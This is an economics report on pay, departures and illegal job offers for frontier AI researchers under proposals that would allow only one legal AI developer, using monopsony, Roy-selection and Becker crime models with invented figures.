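# One legal employer for frontier AI research: pay, exits and illegal offers

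## The proposals for a single legal developer and the jobs they would leave open

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would make it illegal to develop the most capable AI systems anywhere except in one international project. Proponents want to end a race between companies and countries that they consider dangerous. Such a law would also leave only one legal employer for this work. The people who know how to build these systems probably number in the thousands, and several companies now compete to employ them.

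In June 2025 Meta was assembling a team of 50 people to work on AI that surpasses human intelligence. *Meta Is Reportedly Offering Up to Nine-Figure Pay for Researchers* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the pay packages ranged from seven to nine figures. Few people get such an offer, but anyone who does can show it to their current employer and ask for more. If there were only one legal developer, a researcher who trains large language models could still turn down its salary, but no other lab would bid for them because it could not lawfully use their skill. The researcher could only use the pay available in other kinds of work to bargain.

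Economists call a labour market with only one employer a monopsony, and they also use the word when one employer can set pay as if it were the only one. A worker's outside option is the best alternative to their present job, counting pay and everything else they value. Suppose, with invented figures, that two labs would each pay a researcher $2 million a year and a trading firm would pay $500,000. While both labs compete, neither can offer much less than $2 million without losing the researcher to the other. If the law closes one lab, the researcher's outside option drops to the trading job, whose value also depends on its hours, how interesting the work is and its freedom from secrecy rules. The remaining lab would not necessarily cut pay that far, and the size of the cut would depend on how many of its staff would leave.

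In this report, frontier development means training or designing AI systems above a legal threshold that only the project may exceed. Below-threshold work means the AI research and products that stay legal outside the project. Most proposals set the threshold in floating-point operations (FLOP), the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a system.

### What the proposals offer researchers

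*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) contains the clearest proposal for a single legal developer. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world permitted to do advanced AI research beyond a defined capability level. Member states would require cloud-computing providers to block any outside training run above a set size. The consortium would attract staff with its research, reputation and funding, and with computing resources that nobody else had. The paper does not specify a salary.

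The MAGIC proposal is much more specific about the restrictions. Scientists would undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", work in sealed-off compartments, and sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison. Non-compete clauses would bar them from working on "similar AI projects" for a time after they left. The paper doesn't say for how long, or define "similar". A broad reading would keep former MAGIC scientists out of AI jobs that remain legal for everybody else. Anyone weighing an offer from MAGIC would therefore have to consider the later jobs they might lose, and current staff would have less to gain by leaving.

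Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a looser design, "Intelsat for AGI", named after the intergovernmental consortium that built a global satellite network. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can.) Nine founding countries, led by the United States, would agree to ban frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty would still let a member train a model above 10^27 FLOP if the organisation approves and overseers can verify that the model will not gain the ability to automate AI research in any meaningful way. So a few licensed employers of frontier researchers might remain outside the project.

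Intelsat for AGI would contract the development work out to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The project would sell a 23 per cent block of shares in stages to companies, individuals and later members, with individuals able to buy non-voting shares. A researcher could therefore invest in the project's profits on the same terms as any other buyer, but the draft does not provide for granting shares to staff. A contractor could still pay its people in its own stock, but the project would own the models and other intellectual property, so the value of that stock would depend on the terms of the contract.

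The proposal does mention recruitment, as a reason for the United States to take part. Forethought expects that some of the best American researchers would be reluctant to work for a purely national government project, and that an international one could more easily hire them and get them to tolerate heavy security. Foreign researchers might also be more willing to help if the United States would not end up wholly dominant. To get the United States to negotiate, other countries could threaten, among other things, to ban their citizens from working for US-based AI projects. These claims concern motives other than money, and the note cites no survey or hiring record to support them.

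*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) discusses pay directly, but the lab it proposes would not have a monopoly. The paper suggests merging two leading labs, one from each country, into a lab called OpenSeek. To attract the best researchers, OpenSeek would need to offer "the highest pay", the most impressive colleagues and the most extensive resources. It would also have "global competitors", and because the purpose of the merger is to stay ahead of them, it would have to outbid them for researchers. If a treaty then outlawed those competitors, OpenSeek would lose its commercial reason to offer the highest pay and would need another reason to keep doing so.

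The ban would therefore create the monopsony, and an international laboratory can exist without a ban. Bostrom (2025) makes the same point about monopoly in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, noting that a research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, would not by itself stop companies or governments from running competing projects, and that the original Intelsat did not stop the Soviet Union from helping to build a rival satellite system. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage treats whether a "CERN for AI" would consolidate AI development or work alongside the existing industry as an open design choice. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge favours consolidation. His plan, outlined in the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI*, pairs a central frontier project with a monitoring agency, and only countries that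 signed up to verifiable rules could accumulate large amounts of computing power.

### An agreement that leaves no legal developer

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, wants to go further and halt frontier development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty written for MIRI's Technical Governance Team. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor runs above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the paper's estimate. The treaty would forbid a new model of that size, but Intelsat for AGI would allow it because its threshold is about 250 times that amount.

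With no project to hire them, frontier researchers would have no lawful buyer for the restricted part of their skill. This is harsher than monopsony, which makes the draft a useful comparison. The draft could also lead to a single employer later, since it mentions a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions.

The articles on research would limit what work these people could do next. Article VIII restricts work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered computers, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. A technical body would sort the restricted topics into controlled research, which may continue under monitoring, and banned research. Governments must not help with banned research in any form, including funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing.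 The article also permits and encourages AI research for particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling.

Under Article IX, which covers verification, inspectors could interview people who used to work on restricted topics, place auditors inside selected organisations and monitor former researchers' employment status. The operative text of the two articles gives displaced researchers no income, retraining or guaranteed post, and it sets no budget for supporting them. The idea of support appears in the commentary, which acknowledges that experts "may find themselves unemployed as a result of this agreement". Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful employment, and they treat incentives of this kind as a complement to penalties.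 They also raise the possibility of paying whistleblowers. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, again lists the centre among the precedents for Article IX.

Their headcount estimates are useful for any version of the single-developer idea. They counted 2,708 people named as contributors in the technical reports and announcements of six leading models. After allowing for companies that publish no such lists, they estimate that top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. They believe that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical. They quote the head of one industry lab, who would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model.

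It is unclear how many of those 5,000 a single project would want. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, imagines a CERN-like AI effort with hundreds of permanent staff and many more collaborators. At that size, most of today's frontier workforce would have to look elsewhere, whatever the project paid. Selection rules would exclude others. Hausenloy and colleagues would choose MAGIC's staff by expertise, security checks, conflicts of interest and the balance of nationalities. A researcher who failed the security check would have no legal employer for frontier skills, as under the MIRI draft. MAGIC would also stop building whenever it could not prove its current systems safe.

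### One funder or one employer

A single source of money can fund several employers. Bostrom compares AI companies with American defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Boeing and Northrop Grumman. The US government is the main buyer of what these private firms make, which gives it monopsony power over the price of aircraft and missiles. But an engineer who dislikes the pay at Boeing can still apply to Lockheed Martin.

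The draft treaty in Intelsat for AGI would let the project fund either a single company, which would then be the sole employer, or several. Its list of major decisions, however, refers to choosing "which lab" gets the contract, in the singular. If the project funded three companies and let them recruit freely, researchers could use an offer from one to bargain with another much as they do now, within the budget that the member states allowed.

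Even several contractors would not guarantee competition for staff. The project might reimburse salaries only up to a ceiling, or forbid its contractors to recruit from one another. Either way, it would in effect set pay as a single employer. MAGIC's fallback design, a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs, may not guarantee competition either. Each lab would have its own scientific direction, but the description does not specify whether each could set its own pay.

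Private ownership would not guarantee researchers a choice of legal employers either. In one variant of Bostrom's proposal, a publicly traded company receives the only licence to build AGI and buys up its competitors. Even if people around the world held its shares, its researchers would still have only one legal employer.

### Limits on training or limits on research

The other design choice is what the law forbids. A limit on large training runs alone would leave a good deal of frontier knowledge usable elsewhere. A specialist in training algorithms could take a university post, test ideas on small models, publish the results and teach students. The Intelsat for AGI draft would leave this route fairly open, because its obligations on members concern training runs. Under the MIRI draft, the specialist would be limited to applied work and whatever controlled research the technical body allowed,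 because a university could not host, teach or publish the banned research. The hardware rule would also affect universities. Computing clusters larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent would have to move into monitored facilities, and MIRI notes that 16 is roughly what a well-funded university lab has.

Scher and colleagues give a technical reason for restricting research as well as training. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of given ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a fixed ceiling on training would allow more capable models each year. Over five years the reduction would be a factor of 243, so a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10^24 to hold capability constant. The estimate describes past language models, and progress might well slow if most of the people responsible for it were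 dispersed or under secrecy rules. Still, both single-project proposals provide for the problem, since MAGIC would lower its threshold over time and Intelsat for AGI could revise its own.

This makes below-threshold work a less secure outside option for researchers than it first appears. A job that is legal when someone leaves the project could fall under the project's monopoly a few years later. A government that wanted to avoid repeatedly lowering the threshold would also have a motive to restrict research, which would rule out some university jobs.

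### The remaining options

Someone who would not or could not work for the project would have these alternatives:

- Below-threshold AI work. MAGIC would leave narrow systems such as medical imaging and fraud detection untouched. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) raises the possibility that many companies could adapt a central project's models and compete to sell access to them, which would create jobs close to the frontier without any frontier training.
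- Finance, where trading firms pay for mathematics and programming. None of these proposals restricts that work unless a firm trains very large models or does restricted research.
- Academia, as far as the law on research allows.
- Other sciences. Biology, materials and climate research can all use people who know machine learning, and the MIRI draft expressly encourages such work.
- Living on savings. A researcher who has already earned several million dollars can refuse any salary for years, so for this group low pay elsewhere is a weak reason to stay with the project.
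- A country that has not joined. It could run frontier development openly and hire for it. Under Intelsat for AGI it would lose AI-related trade, and under the MIRI draft it would face export controls on chips and possibly sanctions or visa bans.
- A hidden effort inside a member country, where the work would be a violation and the researcher would risk whatever penalty that country had set.

Most of the legal jobs on this list pay for general ability, or for knowledge that is useful well away from the frontier. Unsanctioned efforts, meaning open development in a non-member country or hidden development in a member country, would pay for the frontier skill itself. Apart from any licensed exceptions, they are the only employers that would value a researcher for the same reason the project does. With enough money and chips, they would restore some of the bidding for researchers that the law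 had removed. Scher and colleagues name both kinds as threats to their agreement, and they wrote the ban on assistance broadly enough to cover a company in one country that employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

There seems to be no direct study of a labour market like this one, and the single employer does not exist, so nobody can observe it. Governance research has mostly covered other topics. Forethought, for example, compares one Western project with several on racing, concentration of power and security against theft, but has no heading on researchers' pay. The evidence therefore has to be indirect. Histories of weapons scientists and of occupations with one dominant employer cover secrecy and illegal offers, but there are few of them, and each case has its own politics. Surveys and experiments can show what AI researchers say they would accept, though saying they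 would change jobs is easier than doing it. Pay and hiring records show current conditions in the AI market. Studies of other labour markets, for instance after a state banned non-compete clauses, measure the size of the effects, but the workers in them mostly had other employers in the same trade to turn to. Economic theory does not give the size of the effects, but it identifies what that size would depend on, above all how readily researchers would leave if the project paid them less.

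## Theory of how one employer sets pay and staff numbers

Economists measure workers' readiness to leave by the labour supply elasticity, the percentage change in the number of people willing to work for an employer when its pay changes by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is 2, an employer that cuts pay by 10 per cent loses about 20 per cent of its workforce. In the textbook competitive market the elasticity is infinite, because everyone leaves an employer that pays a cent less than the going rate. Manning (2003), in *Monopsony in Motion*, finds this implausible for any real workplace and concludes that employers generally have some power over pay.

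Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, measure an employer's power over pay by the elasticity rather than by the number of employers. A firm with many rivals can have this power if its staff particularly like working there, and a very large employer may have little of it if its workers see other jobs as close substitutes. So a legal monopoly on frontier development would give the project power over pay only to the extent that researchers value the remaining jobs much less than jobs at the project.

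### Why a sole employer stops hiring early

The standard result goes back to Joan Robinson's 1933 book *The Economics of Imperfect Competition*, which introduced the word monopsony. In *Monopsonistic Exploitation of Labour*, a chapter from a later edition, Robinson (1969) assumes that all workers are equally good at the job but that the employer must keep raising the wage to attract more of them. It may have to tempt them from better-paid occupations, cover the cost of moving from distant regions, or overcome a preference for other work. An AI project would face all three obstacles if it recruited from trading firms, asked people to move to its host country and competed with universities for those who want to publish. Robinson also assumes that everyone gets the higher wage, including those who would have stayed for less.

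As an invented example, suppose the project employs 1,000 researchers at $1.8 million a year each, and one more would add $3 million to the value of its output (the marginal product). Everyone willing to work there for $1.8 million already does, so the project must raise pay to hire more. If the labour supply elasticity is 1.5, hiring ten more people requires a raise of two-thirds of 1 per cent, or $12,000. The ten would cost about $18.1 million, and giving the existing 1,000 the same raise would cost another $12 million. The project would therefore spend $30.1 million to gain $30 million of output, so it stops at 1,000, even though others would have come for far less than they would have produced.

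The general formula follows from the same steps. Call pay *w*, the number of staff *N* and the elasticity *e*. Adding one person raises the headcount by the fraction 1/*N*, which requires a pay rise of *w*/(*eN*) each. Across *N* existing staff that comes to *w*/*e*, so the full cost of one more hire is *w* + *w*/*e*. An employer that wants the largest surplus of output over payroll hires until this cost equals the marginal product, which gives:

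pay = marginal product × *e* / (1 + *e*)

The gap between marginal product and pay, as a share of marginal product, is the markdown. Under this formula it equals 1/(1 + *e*).

Suppose several labs compete, each faces an elasticity of 6, and the marginal product stays at $3 million however many people they hire. Each pays about $2.57 million, a markdown of 14 per cent. If a single project replaces them and faces the whole occupation's elasticity of 1.5, it pays $1.8 million, a markdown of 40 per cent. Pay falls to 0.7 of its earlier level, and the number of people in the field falls by about 41 per cent, because 0.7 to the power 1.5 is about 0.59. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have 5,000 technical staff, and a fall of that size would leave about 2,900.

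The values of 6 and 1.5 are assumptions, since nobody has measured either for frontier AI research. Most estimates for individual firms in other labour markets lie between 1 and 4, according to Caldwell and colleagues.

### The competition that a ban removes

A researcher who leaves one lab can go to another lab or leave frontier work altogether. Caldwell and colleagues split the elasticity facing one employer in the same way, into a part from workers who switch between competing employers and a part from workers who enter or leave the market. (They add a smaller refinement, that higher pay may draw the attention of people who had not considered the employer.) A ban ends switching between labs, but researchers can still leave for other work, except research that the law also restricts.

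The Cournot model, the simplest model of a market with few employers, quantifies this difference. In an occupation with a labour supply elasticity of 1.5, total employment must fall by 1.5 per cent for pay to fall by 1 per cent. If four equal labs employ everyone in the occupation and one lab makes the whole cut, it loses 6 per cent of its own staff, while the other three also pay the lower rate without losing anyone. The elasticity facing a lab is therefore the occupation's elasticity divided by the lab's share of the workforce, here 1.5 / 0.25 = 6. A sole employer has the whole workforce, so it faces an elasticity of 1.5 and keeps all of the saving.

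The table repeats the calculation for other values of the occupation's elasticity, with the marginal product still at $3 million and four equal labs before the ban.

| Occupation's elasticity | Pay with four labs | Pay with one employer | Fall in pay | Fall in number of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2.00m | $1.00m | 50% | 29% |
| 1 | $2.40m | $1.50m | 38% | 38% |
| 1.5 | $2.57m | $1.80m | 30% | 41% |
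| 3 | $2.77m | $2.25m | 19% | 46% |
| 6 | $2.88m | $2.57m | 11% | 49% |

As researchers become more willing to leave, the pay cut shrinks but more of them go. At an elasticity of 6, the sole employer pays only 11 per cent less than the four labs did, yet almost half the field goes elsewhere. A modest fall in pay after a ban could therefore accompany a large loss of staff.

The figures for lost staff are probably too high, because the marginal product would not stay constant. If computing power were scarce, each departure would leave more of it for the people who remained. Their marginal product would rise, and the project would pay more and lose fewer people than the table shows.

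The Cournot rule also treats the labs as interchangeable, but they differ for someone who joined one because of its approach to safety or a particular colleague. Caldwell and colleagues think such differences between jobs are probably the main source of employers' power, more than the number of employers. They give a formula from work by Berger and others that allows for both factors. Suppose researchers would move between labs with an elasticity of 6 even if each lab were tiny, and would leave the occupation with an elasticity of 1.5. A lab with a quarter of the payroll then faces an elasticity of about 3.4 and pays $2.32 million. Moving to one employer that pays $1.8 million would cut pay by 22 or 23 per cent instead of 30, because the labs were already using some of their power to hold pay down. However, the formula does not count people who would work only for a particular kind of lab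 and might refuse the project at any ordinary salary.

Contracts can also weaken the remaining competition. If non-compete clauses like MAGIC's reduced the elasticity from 1.5 to 1, the project's best salary would drop from $1.8 million to $1.5 million. The elasticity also depends on how much time people have to respond. Few researchers can change careers in a month, so a pay cut might drive away almost no one in its first year but many people by its third.

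### Different pay for different people

The sole employer stops hiring early only because raising pay to attract one more person means raising it for everyone. Suppose three researchers would each produce $3 million, and their reservation wages (the lowest pay at which they would take or keep the job) are $500,000, $1.5 million and $2.5 million. At a uniform $1.8 million, the employer hires two of them. If it knew all three reservation wages and could pay each person exactly that, it would hire all three for $4.5 million. No one would leave the field, and the employer would keep a larger surplus than under uniform pay. The researcher with the worst alternatives would lose most, with pay falling from $1.8 million to $500,000.

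Individual bargaining produces something in between. Caldwell and colleagues describe a bargain in which each worker receives their outside option plus a fixed share of the gap between it and the marginal product. With an even split, the three researchers would earn $1.75 million, $2.25 million and $2.75 million. All three would work for the project, so staff numbers would not fall, which is a serious challenge to the 41 per cent figure.

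It is also closer to how AI labs now hire, at least at the top, as the wide range of Meta's reported offers suggests. An international project might find the practice harder to sustain. It would not know people's reservation wages, and they would have a strong incentive to exaggerate them. Staff also compare salaries. Caldwell and colleagues describe a study of an American retailer in which workers' decisions to quit depended weakly on market wages but strongly on close co-workers' pay. Public employers also often have pay scales that leave little room for individual deals.

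A uniform salary works especially badly if the most productive people are also the most willing to leave. Suppose half the staff produce $4 million each and have an elasticity of 2, while the other half produce $2 million each and have an elasticity of 1. The averages are still $3 million and 1.5, but the best single salary rises from $1.8 million to $2 million because a lower salary would drive away too many of the most productive people. Even at $2 million, the project would lose some productive researchers whom it could have kept with a separate, higher offer.

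### Reasons to pay more than the formula

The formula also assumes that the employer wants the largest possible surplus. A project set up by treaty might instead have a target for staff numbers, and then it would pay whatever filled the posts. Starting from the 5,000 people and $2.57 million of the earlier example, it would have to go on paying $2.57 million to keep everyone. To fill 500 posts, a number in line with Pierre Baldi's picture of a CERN-like institute, it would need only about $550,000. That is much less than the surplus-maximising salary, and a wish for profit has nothing to do with it. (The calculation stretches a constant elasticity a very long way, and the 500 people who would accept the least are not necessarily the 500 whom the project most wants.)

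A safety-minded project might instead want more researchers than it needs for building systems, to check those systems or to keep skilled people away from unsanctioned efforts. Raising pay to attract them would cost it little at first. In the example with an elasticity of 1.5, raising pay from $1.8 million to $2.1 million would attract 26 per cent more staff and reduce the surplus by between 5 and 6 per cent. Caldwell and colleagues make the general point that moderate departures from the most profitable wage hardly affect the profit of an employer with power over pay.

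Staff are also a small part of the cost of frontier AI. *CERN for AI*, a proposal by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues from the International Center for Future Generations, estimates that a European institute would cost €31.5 billion from 2025 to 2028. Of this, €4.5 billion would pay 3,000 staff an average of €500,000 a year for three years, and €13 billion would buy AI chips. Doubling everyone's pay would raise the total by about 14 per cent, and halving it would cut the total by about 7 per cent. The chips, connections and buildings come to €24.5 billion, or about €8 million for each member of staff, so an institute that economised on salaries and could not fill its posts would leave very expensive equipment underused. Juijn and colleagues expect the project to fail if it can't attract the necessary people.

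The costing is for an institute that would have to compete with American companies, and its average salary covers everyone from leading scientists to support staff. If the 3,000 staff earned a higher average of €1.8 million, they would cost €16.2 billion, more than the chips. Paying €2.57 million instead would add €6.9 billion, about 16 per cent of the enlarged budget and enough to matter to finance ministries. Still, there is no sign in these sums that a project would have to hold down pay to be affordable. Caldwell and colleagues distinguish between having monopsony power and exercising it, and a well-funded project could have a great deal of it and leave most of it unused. Its funders might use it anyway, because of public pay rules, for example, or voters' dislike of million-euro salaries.

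The basic formula leaves out a further cost of low pay. An employer that pays workers less than their marginal product is worse off whenever one leaves, as Manning (2010) points out. In the example, each resignation costs the sole employer $1.2 million a year in lost surplus, against about $430,000 for one of the competing labs. The lower the salary, the more the sole employer would gain from other ways of keeping people, such as non-compete clauses or bonuses that leavers forfeit.

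Resignations can also spread. *Worker Runs* (Hoffmann and Vladimirov, 2025) models a firm whose prospects worsen when hard-to-replace people leave, which gives others a reason to follow. The firm's cheapest protection is to combine a fixed wage with pay that rises for the remaining staff when colleagues leave, such as a share of a bonus pool. If 1,000 staff share a $300 million pool, each gets $300,000. If 200 leave, the others get $375,000 each. The model concerns firms that can decline and fail, and researchers at a sole legal employer would have no rival lab to join. But if a few respected scientists resigned, their colleagues might well doubt that the project would succeed, and a pay cut that looked safe based on average elasticities could lose far more people than expected.

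Secrecy can also affect pay. Caldwell and colleagues combine monopsony with an older theory, efficiency wages, in which employers pay above the market rate so that staff have something to lose if they are dismissed for slacking. The same reasoning can apply to breaking security rules. Suppose breaking a rule is worth $100,000 a year to a researcher, and the chance of being caught and dismissed is one in four. The researcher will comply only if the job pays at least $400,000 more than their outside option. A project that could select people by their outside options would do best to pay $1.96 million instead of $1.8 million. If it could not tell who had good alternatives, the effect could go in either direction, because a higher salary would also attract people who would break the rules.

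### Researchers who bargain together

Researchers could respond to a single employer by having one union or professional association negotiate for all of them. The two sides would then divide the difference between the value of what researchers produce and the pay they would accept elsewhere. The theory does not determine how they would divide it.

A negotiated minimum salary would change hiring as well as pay. If the project must pay everyone $2.5 million, one more hire costs $2.5 million and no longer raises anyone else's salary, so the project has no reason to stop hiring early. With a marginal product of $3 million, it would hire everyone willing to work for $2.5 million, 64 per cent more people than at $1.8 million. Caldwell and colleagues cite several studies that find smaller markdowns in unionised firms.

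The union's strength would depend on how much the project lost during a strike. The few hundred people whom Scher and colleagues consider critical could organise fairly easily, and a government racing a rival would badly want them back. But a project like MAGIC, which would already accept pauses for safety, might be willing to wait, and member governments could prohibit strikes on security grounds.

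### What today's top salaries pay for

All of these calculations start from an invented marginal product. Using today's salaries instead would assume that labs pay people roughly what they produce. That may be true of the best-paid researchers, because a small improvement in method is worth a great deal when it applies to a very large investment. An idea that made the European costing's €13 billion of chips 1 per cent more productive would be worth about €130 million. Economists have used a similar argument, Sherwin Rosen's 1981 "superstar" theory, to explain very high earnings in show business.

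Rivalry between employers could produce the same salaries. Glode and Lowery (2016), in *Compensating Financial Experts*, model banks that compete for a limited number of skilled traders. A trader helps one bank get a better price at another's expense, so a bank that fails to hire a trader risks having to trade against them. Banks therefore bid more than the trader earns for them, and Glode and Lowery call the excess a "defense premium". They suggest that the same could happen when a few technology companies compete for the most gifted scientists in a patent race.

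Suppose a researcher would add $3 million to the output of whichever of two AI labs hired them, and would cost the other lab $2 million in lost customers. Each lab is $5 million better off if it hires the researcher than if its rival does, so the two can bid the salary up to $5 million, even though the researcher produces only $3 million. If one lab closes, the other has no reason to pay the extra $2 million. In Glode and Lowery's model, workers whom no rival would hire receive only their reservation wage.

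Two features of the model seem to fit frontier AI. The premium tends to be high where a few firms compete directly, since losing a worker to any one rival matters less when there are many. The premium can also spread to other employees with the same skills, even if their own work harms no rival, when firms can easily move people between tasks. A research engineer on an AI product team could therefore earn more because of the competition over the people who train the largest models, and would lose the extra pay when that competition ended.

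Benkert, Letina and Liu (2023), in *Startup Acquisitions*, show how rivalry can put people in the wrong jobs. In their model, either of two established firms can buy a start-up for its staff, and one may do so to stop its competitor from getting stronger, even when those people would produce more at the start-up or the competitor. A firm that bought a technology for this reason could later license it to the competitor, but it cannot license its employees. They note that direct hiring can have similar effects, and give Microsoft's recruitment of staff from the AI start-up Inflection as an example. A single project would have no legal competitor to keep talent from, so it could in principle assign people to the work that suited them best.

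If today's top salaries mostly reflect what researchers produce, the project could still pay less, but it would lose a lot of output with each person who left as a result, so it would have good reason to pay well. If the salaries mostly reflect rivalry, the project could cut much of that pay without losing output, as long as pay stayed above the minimum researchers would accept. Whatever the reason for the original salary, a researcher with a $1 million alternative may stay when pay drops from $5 million to $2 million, while one with a $3 million alternative will leave.

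High salaries alone cannot show which explanation is right, since both predict them. Philippon and Reshef, cited by Glode and Lowery, found that superstar effects account for only a small part of the rise in financial executives' pay, but this is weak evidence about AI. The two explanations also overlap. Part of a researcher's value to a lab is revenue won from other labs, which counts as output for the lab but not for the industry as a whole. A project with no legal rivals would not earn that revenue, so a ban might also lower the marginal product in the formula.

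A ban might not end defensive bidding either. An unsanctioned effort that hired a leading researcher could harm the project and the governments behind it far more than losing a customer would. That would give them the same reason that banks have in Glode and Lowery's model to pay someone more than that person produces. If preventing the harm were worth $2 million a year, the project could justify paying up to $5 million for a researcher who produced $3 million, but only if the researcher might otherwise accept the illegal offer.

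## Theory of who leaves and when an illegal offer is accepted

The elasticity predicts how many researchers would leave the project after a pay cut, but not which ones. Losing ten people who design training algorithms could set the project back much further than losing ten others. Economists usually approach this problem through a 1951 paper by A. D. Roy, who imagined an economy with two occupations, hunting rabbits and fishing. Williams (2015), in *Self-selection*, explains that Roy wanted to know whether the people best suited to each occupation would choose it. In the model, everyone has some skill at both but can practise only one, and they pick the one that pays them more.

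Heckman (2021), in *The Roy Model and the Generalized Roy Model*, writes a person's wage as the sum of their skills, each multiplied by its price in that line of work. A ban cuts the legal price of frontier skill outside the project to roughly zero but doesn't change the prices of other skills. Suppose two researchers each earn $2 million while labs compete. One is a mathematician whom a trading firm would pay $1.5 million. The other knows how to keep a training run going across 100,000 chips, and their best legal offer outside the project is $400,000. Although the two earn the same before the ban, the mathematician can leave far more easily after it.

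### Who leaves under a flat salary

Suppose the project pays everyone $600,000, slightly more than the salary that would fill 500 posts in the earlier example. The table shows the choices of four invented researchers, first if only pay matters to them and then if they also care about the work.

| Speciality | Yearly output at the project | Best legal pay elsewhere | Choice on pay alone | Value they put on the project's work | Choice counting the work |
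|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training algorithms | $5m | $1.5m | Leaves | $1.2m | Stays |
| Very large training runs | $4m | $0.4m | Stays | $0.5m | Stays |
| Software for AI chips | $3m | $0.9m | Leaves | $0.4m | Stays |
| Training data | $1m | $0.4m | Stays | −$0.3m | Leaves |

If people decide on pay alone, the project loses the algorithm designer and the chip programmer, who together produce $8 million of the group's $13 million. It keeps the specialist in large training runs, who is more productive than the chip programmer, because no other legal employer can use that skill. A flat salary therefore drives away the people whose skills are well paid elsewhere, who are only sometimes the most productive.

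The result reverses if the best researchers also care most about frontier work. At the same $600,000, the project then keeps the three most productive people and loses only the data specialist, who dislikes the secrecy enough to count the work as a drawback.

Motives can affect who takes a job even when pay is the same. *Punitive Police?* models this in law enforcement and identifies circumstances in which people with an unusually strong wish to punish wrongdoers choose jobs that let them do it. This only weakly supports the hopeful case in the table, because keen people aren't necessarily good at the job. It also suggests a problem for a safety-minded project, since the people willing to accept low pay might be those most eager to build very capable systems.

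Economists have often tested Roy's model on migration. In *Self-Selection of Emigrants*, Borjas, Kauppinen and Poutvaara used records of the whole Danish population and found strong evidence that higher earners were more likely to emigrate. Pay differences in Denmark are small by international standards, so this fits the model's prediction that high earners tend to leave a flat pay scale. But a Danish engineer can usually do the same job abroad, while someone leaving the project for a legal job has to give up frontier work, which may keep some high earners on the project.

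Qualifications would also be a poor basis for predicting departures. The usual version of the model predicts that Mexican migrants to the United States will have less schooling than people who stay, but the evidence often shows the opposite. *Why Is the Roy-Borjas Model Unable to Predict International Migrant Selection* resolves the conflict by measuring two kinds of occupational skill instead of years of education. Counting doctorates would be similarly uninformative for the project, since it would treat the first two researchers in the table as equals.

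Roy assumed that the logarithms of skills follow a normal distribution. *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model* (Honore and Heckman, 1990) showed that most of the main results still hold if the distribution of skill differences is log concave, which roughly rules out very heavy tails. Nobody has measured that distribution among frontier researchers, and the condition might fail in a field where a few people are worth vastly more than the rest.

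### The lowest illegal offer a researcher would accept

So far the researchers have chosen only among legal jobs. An unsanctioned effort would also have to compensate them for the risk of punishment. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treats crime as an ordinary economic choice. People commit an offence if they expect more utility from it than from using their time and resources in other ways. Becker writes the expected utility as:

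*p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*)

Here *p* is the probability of conviction, *f* is the punishment converted into money, and *U* is the person's utility function. *Y* is the income from the offence, including psychological gains and losses. For a risk-neutral person, the expression reduces to *Y* − *pf*.

The same steps give a condition for a researcher who is considering one year of illegal work. Let *S* be the illegal pay and *W* the researcher's present pay. Let *c* be the money value they put on working legally and on their present colleagues and computing power, all of which they would give up. The offer then brings in *S* − *c*. If *p* is the chance of detection and *L* is the money value of everything they would lose on detection, the researcher accepts if:

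*S* > *W* + *pL* + *c*

*L* includes any fine, the cost of prison and the loss of future legal jobs. Becker points out that the same prison sentence generally costs more to people who could earn more outside, so *L* could be large for AI researchers.

Suppose *W* is $0.6 million, *L* is $10 million and *c* is $0.5 million. If the chance of detection is 30 per cent, the offer must exceed $4.1 million, of which $3 million compensates for the risk. If the chance is 5 per cent, anything over $1.6 million is enough.

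These figures assume that researchers keep their illegal pay after detection. If the authorities confiscate it, the minimum offers rise to about $5.9 million and $1.7 million. Risk aversion, which is commonly modelled with logarithmic utility, also raises the minimum offers. Under that model, a researcher with $12 million of lifetime wealth, including future earnings, would want about $5.2 million at a 30 per cent risk and $2 million at 5 per cent, with no confiscation.

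Becker shows that equal percentage increases in the probability of punishment, *p*, and in its size deter equally only if people are risk-neutral. Risk-averse people respond more to the size of the punishment, and people who enjoy risk respond more to its probability. Becker cites studies of seven major felonies in the United States, which found that offences usually responded more to probability. This suggests that those offenders enjoyed risk, but researchers with high legal salaries may well be more cautious.

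Deferred pay, which staff earn now but receive later if they keep to agreed conditions, can increase *L*, but it deters little where detection is unlikely. If the researcher has $4 million of it at stake, *L* becomes $14 million. The minimum offer then rises from $4.1 million to $5.3 million at a 30 per cent chance of detection, but only from $1.6 million to $1.8 million at 5 per cent. To raise the minimum offer by $1 million, the project would have to hold back about $3.3 million at a 30 per cent chance of detection and $20 million at 5 per cent.

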